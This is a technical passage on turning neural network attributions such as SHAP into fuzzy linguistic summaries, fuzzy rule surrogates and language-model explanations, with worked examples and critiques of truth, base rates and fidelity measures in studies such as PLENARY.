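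A *linguistic variable* is a quantity whose values are words. Income, for instance, can be "low", "medium" or "high", and each word has its own membership function. The functions usually overlap, so an income can be partly medium and partly high. Most developers draw them as triangles or trapezoids, which take only three or four numbers to define.

Membership in "not high" is 1 minus membership in "high". Combining two conditions with "and" requires a *t-norm*, a function that combines two degrees of membership into a single degree and agrees with the ordinary "and" when each is either 0 or 1. The two most common t-norms are the minimum and the product. If a record's membership is 0.8 in "young" and 0.7 in "well paid", its membership in "young and well paid" is 0.7 with the minimum and 0.56 with the product.

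A program that describes an influence with one word must still set a cutoff between words, for example by choosing the word with the highest degree of membership. Degrees of membership are more useful for counting, because a record that is only just high adds only a little to the number of high records.

### Sentences about many records

In 1982 Ronald Yager proposed describing a database with sentences such as "Most young employees are well paid". These sentences are called linguistic summaries. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2014) list their parts:

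- The *summariser* P is the property that the sentence reports ("well paid").
- The *qualifier* R restricts the sentence to some of the records ("young"). It is optional.
- The *quantifier* Q indicates how many of those records have the property ("most").
- The *degree of truth* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the data fit the sentence.

"Among R records, most are P" has the same structure in different words. A user can write the whole sentence and let the software compute its truth, leave one part blank for the software to fill in, or let the software search every combination.

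The quantifier is itself a fuzzy set, defined over proportions. In *On a Fuzzy Querying and Data Mining Interface* (2000), Kacprzyk and Zadrożny define "most" as follows for a proportion y:

- μ(y) = 0 if y is below 0.3
- μ(y) = 2y − 0.6 if y is between 0.3 and 0.8
- μ(y) = 1 if y is above 0.8

The degree of truth is the membership of the proportion of R records that are P:

truth = μ_most( Σᵢ min(μ_R(xᵢ), μ_P(xᵢ)) / Σᵢ μ_R(xᵢ) )

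In *A Computational Theory of Dispositions*, Zadeh applies this calculation to the sentence "overeating causes obesity", which he reads as "most of those who overeat are obese". He adds that this is only one possible reading and does not settle what causality is. The same caution applies to summaries of attributions, because the formula only measures how often two properties occur together.

Two further measures show how much data a sentence rests on. *Support* is the share of records that satisfy both conditions to any degree above zero. *Focus* is the average membership in the qualifier:

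support = (number of records with μ_R > 0 and μ_P > 0) / n

focus = (1/n) × Σᵢ μ_R(xᵢ)

For example, a summary of five records might be "Among records that contribute positively, most have a high value of the feature." A record "contributes positively" if the feature has positive relevance for that record's output.

| Record | Contributes positively (R) | Feature is high (P) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
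| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The proportion is 1.9/2.5 = 0.76, so the truth is 2 × 0.76 − 0.6 = 0.92. Four of the five records satisfy both conditions to some degree, which gives a support of 0.8, and the focus is 2.5/5 = 0.5. Record 4 counts as much towards the support as record 1, although it hardly contributes positively.

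### From speech recordings to sentences

*PLENARY* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Casalino and colleagues, 2022) uses linguistic summaries to describe the SHAP values of a neural network that estimates the state of people with bipolar disorder from their voices on the phone. The researchers cut 1,290 calls by four patients into about 23 million frames of 20 milliseconds, each with 86 acoustic measurements. Psychiatric assessments at 15 visits supplied the labels, which were depression, mania, a mixed state and euthymia (the absence of an episode).

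The network first predicts the severity of ten groups of symptoms, such as anxiety or decreased activity, and then computes the state from these predictions. Its accuracy was 72%, the same as that of a network without the symptom layer. It recognised only 2% of the frames from mania, all of which came from one patient.

PLENARY turns the SHAP values into sentences in four steps:

1. SHAP gives each measurement a relevance for each state and each symptom.
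2. The researchers sort the measurements into four groups that psychiatrists can interpret: energy or loudness (36 measurements), spectrum (33), pitch (12) and voice quality (5).
3. They define the words. "Low" applies fully up to the first quartile, the value below which a quarter of the data lie, and falls to zero at the median. "Medium" peaks at the median and reaches zero at the first and third quartiles. "High" rises from zero at the median to 1 at the third quartile. For the SHAP values, the terms are "positively", "around zero" and "against".
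4. The software computes the truth, support and focus of the sentences and discards the weakest.

With four states, three kinds of contribution, four groups and three levels, there are 144 possible sentences about the states with "most" alone. These are some of the results:

| Among records that contribute … | most have … | Truth | Support | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positively to predicting depression | spectral features at a high level | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
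| positively to predicting depression | voice quality features at a low level | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| around zero to predicting depression | energy features at a high level | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| positively to predicting euthymia | spectral features at a low level | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| against predicting mania | energy features at a low level | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| positively to predicting decreased activity | spectral features at a low level | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

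Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues found the last sentence surprising, because low spectral features also supported the prediction of euthymia.

Grouping the measurements makes the sentences readable but hides differences within a group. Five energy measurements were among the 20 most relevant for depression, but the SHAP values showed a clear positive contribution for only one. Only one energy sentence for depression passed the filter, the one in the table, and it had a truth of 0.12. A psychiatrist who read only the sentences would not learn that one measurement of loudness mattered.

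According to another sentence, most records that contribute positively to predicting mania have pitch features at a high level. This is plausible because it agrees with earlier research on the voices of manic patients. But it is weak evidence about mania, because the SHAP values come from a network that almost never recognises the state and learned it from 32 calls by one person. Even a correct summary of these values could not make the network useful for detecting mania.

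### One psychiatrist's ratings

A psychiatrist rated the sentences as a group on two questionnaires. The first was the System Causability Scale, which measures how well an explanation helps a person understand causes. It has ten statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. The sentences scored 0.7, which is only mildly positive, since the lowest possible score is 0.2 and neutral answers throughout would give 0.6.

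The psychiatrist strongly agreed that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly (5) and agreed that they helped with understanding causality (4). The lowest ratings were for the statements that the level of detail could be changed (1), that the data included all relevant causes (2) and that the explanations were consistent with each other (2).

The second questionnaire was based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. The psychiatrist gave 4 for quantity (as much information as necessary and no more), 5 for quality (truthful and supported by evidence), 5 for relation (relevance) and 3 for manner (clarity and order), an average of 4.25. The top mark for truthfulness is not evidence of faithfulness, and it fits poorly with the inconsistencies the psychiatrist had noticed.

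The psychiatrist also rated the usefulness of individual sentences. Some sentences with a low degree of truth were useful, while some with a high degree were not, especially those about contributions around zero. Sentences about positive contributions were easier to interpret, particularly when they named an extreme level such as "high". Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues conclude that truth and usefulness are different criteria and that neither is necessarily wrong. A program that shows the truest sentences first may therefore begin with several useless ones.

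All of these ratings come from one person. A later pilot study, *How to evaluate fuzzy linguistic summaries and fuzzy association rules*, also measured plausibility. It asked several people about similar explanations in mental health monitoring, and 75% agreed that the explanations addressed important clinical aspects.

### The base-rate problem

A summary can be true simply because most records have the property anyway. PLENARY's second test shows how easily this happens. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues trained a network on 972 responses to a survey about mental health in technology companies, to predict whether a person had sought treatment. They published the 21 sentences about the treatment class with a truth above 0.5. The table below arranges them by feature, so that each row shows how true the same statement is of three groups of records:

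| "Most of them have …" | Contribute against | Contribute around zero | Contribute positively |
|---|---|---|---|
| age at a low level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wellness programme at a medium level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| anonymity at a low level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| physical health consequences at a medium level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| co-workers at a medium level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mental health interview at a medium level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
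| leave at a low level | 0.5 or less | 0.65 | 1 |
| seeking help at a medium level | 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less | 0.77 |

For six of the eight features, the statement is fully true whether the feature counted for treatment, against it or neither. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues infer from the sentence about age and positive contributions that younger employees are more willing to seek treatment. But the same sentence is just as true of the records where age counted against treatment, so it supports the opposite conclusion equally well. They notice that age appears in all three groups and put this down to the small size of the SHAP values. Only the last two rows suggest a link between a feature's level and its contribution.

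Expert ratings did not reveal the problem. Experts rated the sentence about anonymity and positive contributions among the very useful ones, although it is equally true of the other two groups. A reader who sees only that sentence will naturally assume that low anonymity is related to the positive contribution.

The evidence for the age sentence is also weak. Its support is 0.42 but its focus is only 0.05, so the records that support it have an average membership of at most 0.05/0.42, or about 0.12, in "contributes positively". Zadeh warned that many low memberships can add up to the same count as a few high ones, and suggested leaving out memberships below a threshold.

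Terms built from quartiles should give some protection against high base rates. If a feature has many different values, evenly spread between the quartiles, the average membership in "high" is about 0.375. "Most records are high" then has a truth of only 0.15 under the definition of "most" used above. The survey results evidently lack this protection, probably because the survey defined its terms differently. With quartile terms, only ages below the median would count as low, so at most half the records could support a sentence about low age, but the published support for age and contributions around zero is 0.83.

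The speech results are more convincing. High values of spectral features occur with positive contributions to depression, and low values with positive contributions to euthymia and mania. The summary sentences all describe the same recordings, so a base rate cannot explain both the high and the low values.

### Comparing the sentence with its base rate

In the example with five records, the average membership in "high" is 3.3/5 = 0.66. The sentence "Most records are high", which doesn't mention the attribution, therefore has a truth of 0.72. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny pointed out in 2000 that truth alone is not enough to judge a summary. They note that truth corresponds to the confidence of an association rule, a pattern such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter", and recommend also measuring how interesting the summary is.

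One such measure is *lift*, the proportion in the group divided by the proportion among all records. For the example, it is 0.76/0.66 = 1.15, which suggests that high values are somewhat more common among records that contribute positively. To check this, we can compute the proportion for the records that do not contribute positively, whose memberships are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0:

| Group | Proportion high, using the minimum | Proportion high, using the product |
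|---|---|---|
| All records | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contribute positively | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Do not contribute positively | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With the minimum, both groups have a larger proportion of high values than all the records together. This is impossible for two groups that make up the whole, and it happens because the minimum counts some records twice. Record 3 is high to a degree of 0.2 and belongs partly to both groups. The minimum adds the full 0.2 to each group, while the product splits it into 0.12 and 0.08. With the product, the lift is 1.02, so high values are almost equally common in both groups. A sentence with a truth of 0.92 thus contains almost no information about the attribution. The product is therefore the better choice for comparing groups in this way.

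A second remedy is to state the comparison in the sentence. *Explaining smartphone-based acoustic data in bipolar disorder* (2022), by some of the PLENARY team, reports that in most calls during mania or its milder form, hypomania, voice quality was low compared with euthymia. For an attribution, the text could read "High values are more common among records where the feature counted for depression than among the others." A program should print this sentence only if the difference is large enough to matter.

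Reversing the sentence can also help. "Among records with a high value, most contribute positively" is closer to telling readers what they usually want to know, which is how a high value affects the output. In the example, the reversed sentence has a proportion of 1.9/3.3 = 0.58 and a truth of 0.55, much lower than the original's 0.92. It also has its own base rate of 0.5, the average degree to which records contribute positively.

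In *On the evaluation of the linguistic summarization of temporally focused time series*, Wilbik and Kacprzyk use Yager's measure of informativeness, which combines truth, focus and specificity. Specificity is higher for words that fit a narrow range of values, so a sentence cannot score well by being vague. If most people in the survey had given the same answer, specificity would not solve the problem, because even a very narrow word would fit most records.

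### Explaining a single prediction

PLENARY describes how a network treats a whole dataset, and Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues leave summaries of individual predictions to future work. *Linguistic Summaries as Explanation Mechanism for Classification Problems* (Wrede, Winands and Wilbik, 2022) proposes a method for individual cases. It finds the words that best describe the case, such as "long petal width" for a flower, and reports how many records with the same description belong to the predicted class.

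For a flower that a classifier had labelled *Iris virginica*, they offered two versions:

- "Almost all flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica" (truth 0.73)
- "Most of the flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica" (truth 1)

In their definition, the truth of "almost all" rises from 0 at a proportion of 0.9 to 1 at 0.95, so a truth of 0.73 corresponds to a proportion of about 0.94. A third of the flowers in the dataset are *Iris virginica*, so the lift is 2.8. Unlike the survey sentences, this one is clearly more informative than the base rate.

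However, the method does not use an attribution. The sentence shows that wide petals are associated with the class in the data, but the decision tree classifier may have relied on petal length instead, which tends to be large in the same flowers. Such a summary can justify a prediction without being faithful to the model. Adding the relevance as a condition, as PLENARY does, would connect the sentence to the model.

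Wrede and colleagues interviewed nine people with a background in AI about five examples. The first, "Almost all flowers with a small petal length are Iris Setosa", scored 4.55 out of 5 for understandability. Participants saw little point in sentences that began with "at least half" or "quite some", and one called such a summary "no better than random". When they could choose between two versions, they tended to prefer the one with the higher truth:

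- Six of the nine preferred "most" with a truth of 1 to "almost all" with a truth of 0.73.
- All nine preferred a sentence with four conditions and a truth of 0.79 to one with two conditions and a truth of 0.27. Both began with "many".

In their follow-up paper, *Towards Explainable Linguistic Summaries*, Wrede, Winands and colleagues (2023) discuss how software could choose among the many possible sentences. They conclude from the interviews that people value a high degree of truth most and prefer stronger quantifiers. A program that followed only these preferences would favour statements that are true of almost every record, so it also needs a check against the base rate. Wrede and colleagues suggest letting users ask for more, for example by adding or removing a condition or trying another quantifier. This would address the PLENARY psychiatrist's complaint about the fixed level of detail.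 Their proposed template for anomalies, "Most records are P and the anomaly is not P", includes the comparison.

Summaries can also explain the results of a model that keeps learning as new data arrive. *Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries for Explaining Online Semi-Supervised Learning* (Casalino and Castellano, 2022) applies them to an algorithm that classifies calls from patients with bipolar disorder when only some of the calls are labelled.

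### How the definitions change the sentence

Wrede and colleagues cite earlier work according to which the choice of membership function has a relatively limited effect. This may hold for the shape of the function, such as a triangle or a trapezoid, but where it rises can decide whether a sentence is true. The next table applies the definition of "most" from Kacprzyk and Zadrożny and three quantifiers from the interview study to the example with five records:

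| Quantifier | Rises from 0 to 1 between | Truth with the minimum (0.76) | Truth with the product (0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most", Kacprzyk and Zadrożny | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| "Most", Wrede and colleagues | 0.8 and 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| "At least three quarters" | 0.7 and 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| "Many" | 0.6 and 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

The sentence with "most" is almost completely true under one published definition and completely false under another. Changing the t-norm has the same effect on the sentence with "at least three quarters". Steep quantifiers are especially sensitive, because a small change in the proportion can move the truth value from 0 to 1.

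The definitions of the words for the features matter just as much. Suppose five loan applicants have incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. Wrede and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and count values up to 0.2 as fully "low". The income of 4 becomes 0.16, so four of the five applicants have a low income, and "Most applicants have a low income" has a truth of 1 under the first definition of "most". With PLENARY's quartile terms, only the incomes of 1 and 2 are low, and the truth drops to 0.2. On the first scale, a single very high income can make all the others count as low. Quartiles avoid this, but they make every word relative to the sample, so a "low" income among bank directors could be high in the general population.

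Quartiles would be a bad choice for relevances. If a feature had a positive relevance in every record, the lowest quarter would still count as "against", and the text would give the wrong sign. The boundary between "positively" and "against" should therefore stay at zero. The width of "around zero" should reflect how much the attribution varies between runs, so that the text does not describe sampling noise as a contribution.

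Wrede and colleagues told the interview participants how the quantifiers ranked from strongest to weakest, but not what they meant numerically. Several participants wanted these definitions and were unsure whether they understood the words as intended. A developer can ask domain experts where a word should begin to apply, recompute each sentence under two or three reasonable definitions and discard sentences whose degree of truth changes greatly. The text can also give the proportions: "The feature is high in 67% of the records where it counted for the prediction, compared with 66% of all records."

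## Building fuzzy rules from attributions

A set of fuzzy rules can compute a network's output for a new case, whereas a linguistic summary only describes the network's attributions. A rule such as "If income is high and debt is low, then approve" reads like a sentence, and a program can apply it to any applicant. If the rules give the same outputs as the network, they can serve as a surrogate model, which people can read in place of the network.

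The main obstacle is the number of possible rules. Ten inputs with three words each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete descriptions of a case, and some networks have a thousand inputs. An attribution can narrow the search by showing which inputs to include in a rule's conditions.

### From training examples to rules

Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, build their surrogate in six steps:

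1. They train a network and compute an attribution for every training example, using integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with gradients. Two further variants combine all three.
2. They divide the range of each input evenly into words such as "low", "medium" and "high", with triangular membership functions.
3. For each example, the program ranks the inputs by relevance and writes three rules, which use the top one, two and three inputs. Each condition takes the word that fits the input best, and the conclusion is the example's class.
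4. The program gives each rule a weight. If two rules have the same conditions but different classes, it keeps the one with the higher weight. It also deletes every rule whose weight is zero or negative.
5. It deletes a longer rule if a shorter one for the same class has a subset of its conditions and is at least as reliable.
6. It keeps only the most reliable rules for each class, usually fewer than half.

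Suppose an approved applicant has an income of 0.9, a debt of 0.2 and savings of 0.5, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and that income has the highest relevance, followed by debt and savings. "High" fits the income to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to 0.2, so the program chooses "high". Its three rules are:

- If income is high, then approve.
- If income is high and debt is low, then approve.
- If income is high, debt is low and savings are medium, then approve.

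The weight compares how well a rule fits examples of its own class with how well it fits the others:

weight = (match − mismatch) / (match + mismatch)

The match is the sum of the rule's membership degrees over the examples of its class, and the mismatch is the same sum over all other examples. Each example counts in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class. If the second rule's membership degrees sum to 12 over approved applicants and 2 over refused ones, and approvals are twice as common as refusals, each refusal counts double and the mismatch is 2 × 2 = 4. The weight is then (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5. Aghaeipoor and colleagues measure reliability by confidence, match/(match + mismatch), which is 0.75 here. A rule therefore has a positive weight only if its confidence is above 0.5.

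To classify a new applicant, the program multiplies the membership degrees of each rule's conditions together with the rule's weight. For an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.1, the second rule gets 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. The rule with the highest value determines the class, so a single rule explains each decision.

The published algorithm ranks inputs by their signed relevance. An input that counted strongly against the output comes last, and rarely gets a condition.

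### Results on six datasets

Aghaeipoor and colleagues compared their rules with those of ECLAIRE, which extracts rules with sharp thresholds by working through the network's hidden layers. They define fidelity as the share of cases in which the surrogate and the network give the same answer.

| Dataset | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | Decide whether exactly one of the first two of ten inputs is above 0.5 | Five rules for the best network; with DeepLIFT, accuracy 96.5% and fidelity 93% |
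| MB_GE_ER | Breast cancer subtype from the activity of 1,000 genes | About 30 rules with two conditions each, using 10.2 genes on average |
| MB_Hist | Tissue type of breast cancer from 1,004 genes | Highest fidelity with only 2 to 2.5 rules, too few to cover every class |
| MAGIC | Particle physics | Fewer and shorter rules than ECLAIRE |
| MiniBoo | Particle physics, 50 inputs | 18.3 inputs used on average; accuracy and fidelity similar to ECLAIRE's |
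| Letter recognition | 26 capital letters from 16 measurements | Accuracy close to the network's, with much simpler rules than ECLAIRE's |

In the XOR task, neither of the two decisive inputs predicts the answer on its own. A standard fuzzy rule learner that used all ten inputs did considerably worse than the attribution-based method. Three of the five rules based on DeepLIFT correctly described the pattern in terms of the first two inputs. The other two rules were less precise and had lower confidence.

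High fidelity can be misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If a network assigns 95% of patients to the same class, a single rule that always predicts that class has a fidelity of 95%. Aghaeipoor and colleagues consider the high fidelity on MB_Hist unreliable for this reason and recommend interpreting fidelity alongside accuracy measures that account for every class.

A more basic limitation is that the rules take their conclusions from the training labels, and the network only influences which inputs appear in the conditions. Two models that have learned the same task will often agree, even if they work in different ways. On the XOR data, the rules were wrong in 3.5% of cases and disagreed with the network in 7%. Since there are only two possible answers, the rules must have been right and the network wrong in at least half of the disagreements, whereas a faithful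 surrogate would have copied the network's mistakes.

The rules also lost less accuracy than the network when Aghaeipoor and colleagues altered the inputs to deceive the network. This is a sign that the rules do not respond to the same things as the network, which is a weakness in an explanation. The researchers present the smaller loss as an advantage, which it is for a model meant to replace the network.

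The choice of attribution method also had no significant effect on accuracy or fidelity, although six datasets are too few to detect small differences. The fidelity scores therefore cannot be used to determine which attribution method was the most faithful.

Basing the rules on the model's predictions makes the comparison more meaningful. *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers* (Tekin, 2026) places the boundaries between words where the model's predictions change. This and several other refinements raised average fidelity from 0.736 for a basic fuzzy method to 0.893. On classification tasks, fidelity was statistically equivalent to that of a decision tree with sharp thresholds, so the fuzzy words reduced fidelity little. On house prices, however, the rules reached only 0.422, against 0.840 for the tree. Tekin's method ranks each input by how much information it gives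 about the class on its own, and does not use attributions. It is weak on XOR-type tasks, where DeepLIFT helped.

### Features that must be present or absent

Klimo and Králik (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Function as a Post-hoc Explanator of the Nonlinear Classifier*, use the attribution itself as the input to the surrogate. They explain the last part of an image network, which assigns a class based on features that the earlier layers have extracted. The method first rescales the importances of the features so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

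ỹ = (y − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Values above 2/3 mean that the feature "must be present", values below 1/3 that it "must be absent", and anything in between that it is irrelevant. The degree of truth is ỹ for a feature that must be present and 1 − ỹ for one that must be absent. Four features with importances of −2, 0.7, 4 and 2.5 give the following codes:

| Importance | Rescaled | Code | Truth |
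|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | must be absent | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | irrelevant | not used |
| 4 | 1 | must be present | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | must be present | 0.75 |

The program combines the conditions by taking the minimum, so the whole code is true to a degree of 0.75. During training, it stores the codes that occur, together with their classes. For a new image, it computes how well the rescaled importances fit each stored code and assigns the image the class of the code that fits best. For example, a stored code that required the fourth feature to be absent would fit this image to a degree of at most 0.25.

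Klimo and Králik tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. They trained ten networks on each and measured how often the surrogate agreed with the network:

| Input to the surrogate | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feature values | 99.20% | 91.83% |
| Gradient | 99.47% | 98.33% |
| DeconvNet | 100.00% | 100.00% |
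| Guided backpropagation | 99.79% | 99.59% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 98.35% | 93.38% |

They conclude that DeconvNet is the best of these inputs for the surrogate. This is surprising because DeconvNet is one of the modified backward passes that Sixt and colleagues found to respond too little to a network's last layers.

### What the agreement proves

The agreement's value as evidence depends on which output the importances explain. *Towards Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Kopčan, 2023), a thesis from the same university that describes the method in more detail, derives the importances from the network's decision. For instance, the LRP calculation starts only from the winning output. The surrogate's inputs therefore already depend on the answer it is supposed to find.

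Suppose, for example, that three features feed directly into two outputs, with weights of 2, −2 and 0 for "shirt" and −2, 2 and 0 for "coat". The gradient of each output is its list of weights, so the code is always "present, absent, irrelevant" when the network predicts "shirt" and "absent, present, irrelevant" when it predicts "coat". A table with these two entries agrees with the network on every picture without using the picture. The explanation for a shirt would even include the claim that the first feature "must be present" when that feature has a value of zero.

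Kopčan's results for DenseNet121, a photograph classifier whose features feed straight into the output layer, follow this pattern. The gradient and DeconvNet each gave every image of a class the same code, and the surrogate agreed with the network 100% of the time. With the raw feature values, which do not depend on the predicted class, agreement was only 40%.

The network for digits and clothes has further layers between the features and the output, so its gradients can vary from image to image. But its codes also seem to work largely as class labels. Kopčan widened the range of irrelevant values until the average code for a digit required only one feature to be present and one to be absent. Agreement was still 99.6% using the gradient, compared with 89.8% using raw values.

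The row for raw values in the table is therefore the most informative, because it is the only row where the surrogate has to find the class by itself. Its results of 99.20% and 91.83% are good, and show that simple conditions on the features can reproduce most of the network's decisions. The higher figures for DeconvNet are not evidence of a better explanation, and the measure may even give higher scores to attributions that do not depend on the image. LRP attributions depend on the feature values, so their codes probably vary more within a class and are harder to match.

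Developers can check for this problem by computing the importances for a class that the network did not predict. If the surrogate always outputs the class used to compute the importances, it is only recovering that label from them. In the clothing example, the surrogate would output "coat" for a shirt if it received the gradient for "coat".

Klimo and Králik acknowledge that their surrogate cannot detect misclassifications. When the network mistakes an 8 for a 6, the surrogate's explanation supports a 6. An explanation of the network should do this, but the surrogate's agreement is not independent evidence that the classification is correct.

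### When zero becomes "must be absent"

The rescaling creates a separate error because it does not map zero to a fixed value. Importances of −1, 0 and 4 become 0, 0.2 and 1. According to the attribution, the feature with importance 0 had no effect, but it gets the code "must be absent" with a truth of 0.8. If all the importances are positive, such as 1, 3 and 5, the feature with importance 1 supports the class but gets the code "must be absent" with a truth of 1. Kopčan notes that the rescaling always produces at least one feature of each kind, unless all the values are equal.

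DeconvNet makes this worse because it replaces negative values with zero. If zero is then the lowest importance, every feature with that value gets the code "must be absent" with full truth. In Kopčan's digit network, an average of 64 of the 84 features had this code with DeconvNet, compared with about 10 with the plain gradient. DeconvNet probably returned no signal for most of the 64.

A simple repair is to divide by the largest absolute importance and keep zero in the middle:

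ỹ = 0.5 + y / (2 × largest absolute importance)

The importances −1, 0 and 4 then become 0.375, 0.5 and 1, so the first two features are irrelevant and the third must be present. "Must" is still too strong, because an importance measures influence, and only removing a feature can show whether it is necessary.

The features are unnamed hidden units, so even a correct code does not yet give a readable sentence. "Feature 71 must be present" means nothing to most people, and Klimo and Králik leave interpreting the features to other work. Kopčan built an interface in which users change a feature's value with a slider while a second network redraws the image. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which classifies images of the digestive tract, ties each condition to a typical example and shows the most similar piece of a real training image. A doctor can then see what tissue a condition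 such as "Abnormal: High" refers to.

### Rules for a single prediction

Some methods write a new rule for each case instead of building a complete set. SHAP-Rule, which Khalyasmaa, Matrenin and Eroshenko (2025) present in *Interpretable Diagnostics with SHAP-Rule*, selects the inputs with the largest absolute SHAP values until they cover a chosen share of the total or reach a maximum number. It describes each input with one of seven terms, from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and joins these descriptions into an if-then rule whose conclusion is the model's own prediction. Khalyasmaa and colleagues report fidelity that often approaches 100%, but such a rule will naturally agree with the model on the case it was written for.

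The format also loses the signs of the attributions. Suppose an approved applicant has high income, with a SHAP value of +3, and high debt, with a SHAP value of −2. The rule would be "If income is high and debt is high, then approve", which suggests that high debt helps. A template with "although" avoids this mistake: "The model approved the application because income is high, although debt is also high."

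*Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026) presents a gradient attribution and a set of rules side by side. Its network detects worn compressors in a simulated naval engine. For each prediction, the method collects similar cases, trains a small fuzzy decision tree on the network's outputs for them and prints the tree's branches as rules. Training on these outputs connects the rules more closely to the network than training on the labels would.

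The two explanations do not always match. For one worn compressor, the attribution gave the highest relevance to air pressure (0.72), followed by exhaust gas pressure (0.55) and fuel flow (0.26). The rules were:

- If exhaust gas pressure is low, then the compressor is degraded (confidence 1).
- If exhaust gas pressure is medium and the compressor's outlet temperature is medium or high, then the compressor is degraded (confidence 0.85).

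Air pressure appears in neither rule, and the outlet temperature is not among the three most relevant inputs. Both explanations may be correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the tree selects conditions that separate the network's outputs among similar cases. When several measurements rise and fall together, the tree needs only one of them. But an engineer who asks which sensor to check first gets two answers. A program that prints both explanations should at least flag inputs that appear in only one of them.

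### Turning fired rules into sentences

A fuzzy rule fires to the degree that its conditions hold. Baaj and Poli (2019), in *Natural Language Generation of Explanations of Fuzzy Inference Decisions*, developed an algorithm that traces this degree back to the parts of the rule responsible for it and then writes an explanation. An example is the rule "If income or savings are high, and debt is low, then approve", applied to someone whose income is high to a degree of 0.3, savings are high to 0.9 and debt is low to 0.8. If "or" takes the maximum and "and" takes the minimum, the rule fires to a degree of 0.8. Income makes no difference here, so the explanation can leave it out: "The system approved the application because savings are high and debt is low."

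Baaj and Poli tested their texts on a system that classifies pasta and report that the explanations were consistent and made the reasoning transparent, despite some limitations. In *Generation of Textual Explanations in XAI*, Poli, Ouerdane and Pierrard (2021) label image regions using fuzzy logic, which can handle vague boundaries and spatial terms. For example, an explanation might state that a region is the liver because of its position relative to another organ.

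In both cases the fuzzy system makes the decision, so a text that follows its rules is faithful to that system. If the rules are a surrogate for a network, the text is faithful only to the surrogate. The program should therefore check that the winning rule gives the same class as the network before printing an explanation. On the XOR data of Aghaeipoor and colleagues, this check would have failed in 7% of cases, and in those cases the text would have explained an answer that the network did not give.

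Many fuzzy systems add up the outputs of several rules, so a system that explains the result in text has to choose which rules to mention. The guide to *rule inspection and analysis* for the software library neuro-fuzzy-toolbox ranks rules by their contribution to the output, which is the rule's degree of firing multiplied by its own output. In one example, the top three rules contribute −0.476, −0.310 and −0.016, so an explanation could reasonably mention only the first two.

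When two sets of rules support the same diagnosis, a text can also combine them. *Virtual Assistant supported by Fusion of Fuzzy Rule-based Explainers* compares four ways of doing this for diabetes and heart disease, using 48 questionnaire responses. The preferred version presents the conditions shared by both sets as the main factors and the rest as supporting evidence. However, the shared conditions may not be the most influential, so this order could contradict an attribution.

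The wording of the rules matters as much as their selection. Stepin, Suffian and colleagues warn in *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems* that fuzzy systems become harder to explain when their words are not grounded in meaning. The even division used by Aghaeipoor and colleagues carries this risk because it defines "high" relative to the sample, as quartile terms do.

### Rules worded by a language model

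A language model can make the rules read more naturally. In *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems*, Perez-Ferreiro, Catala and colleagues (2025) use both to explain heart disease diagnoses. The fuzzy rules provide the reasoning, and the language model turns it into text and answers the user's questions. They found a statistically significant difference in hallucinations (p < 0.001), which they interpret as a sign of good faithfulness. The texts were significantly shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

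A p-value this small means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It does not show how large the difference is. It also does not show how many false statements remain, which a doctor would need to know. The result covers only the step from rules to text, so it would not reveal a rule that misrepresents a network.

The approach is becoming common. *Fuzzy logic in large language models*, a review of recent research, reports that 19 studies (27.1%) use fuzzy refinement to reduce such errors, more than use any other remedy. The review also lists rapid growth in the number of rules as a continuing obstacle. Short rules with conditions chosen by attribution limit that number and make the text easier to check against the rule that fired.

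## Having a language model write the explanation

A language model can turn an attribution into fluent prose without a developer writing templates or rules. But it may reverse a sign that a template program would have copied correctly, or add a reason that isn't in the attribution, and the result will read as smoothly as a correct explanation.

### From the attribution to a narrative

In one simple early version of the method, Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, gave the language model Mistral 7B a list of features with their SHAP values and asked it to explain them in plain language. In their example, Mistral 7B explained that a passenger on the *Titanic* was likely to survive mainly because she was a woman travelling in first class. Zeng and Zhu write that such explanations keep the accuracy of the SHAP values, but they did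 not measure this.

Newer systems give the language model more information and stricter instructions. They usually work as follows:

1. The software runs the network on a case and computes the attribution.
2. It sorts the features by absolute relevance and keeps the top few.
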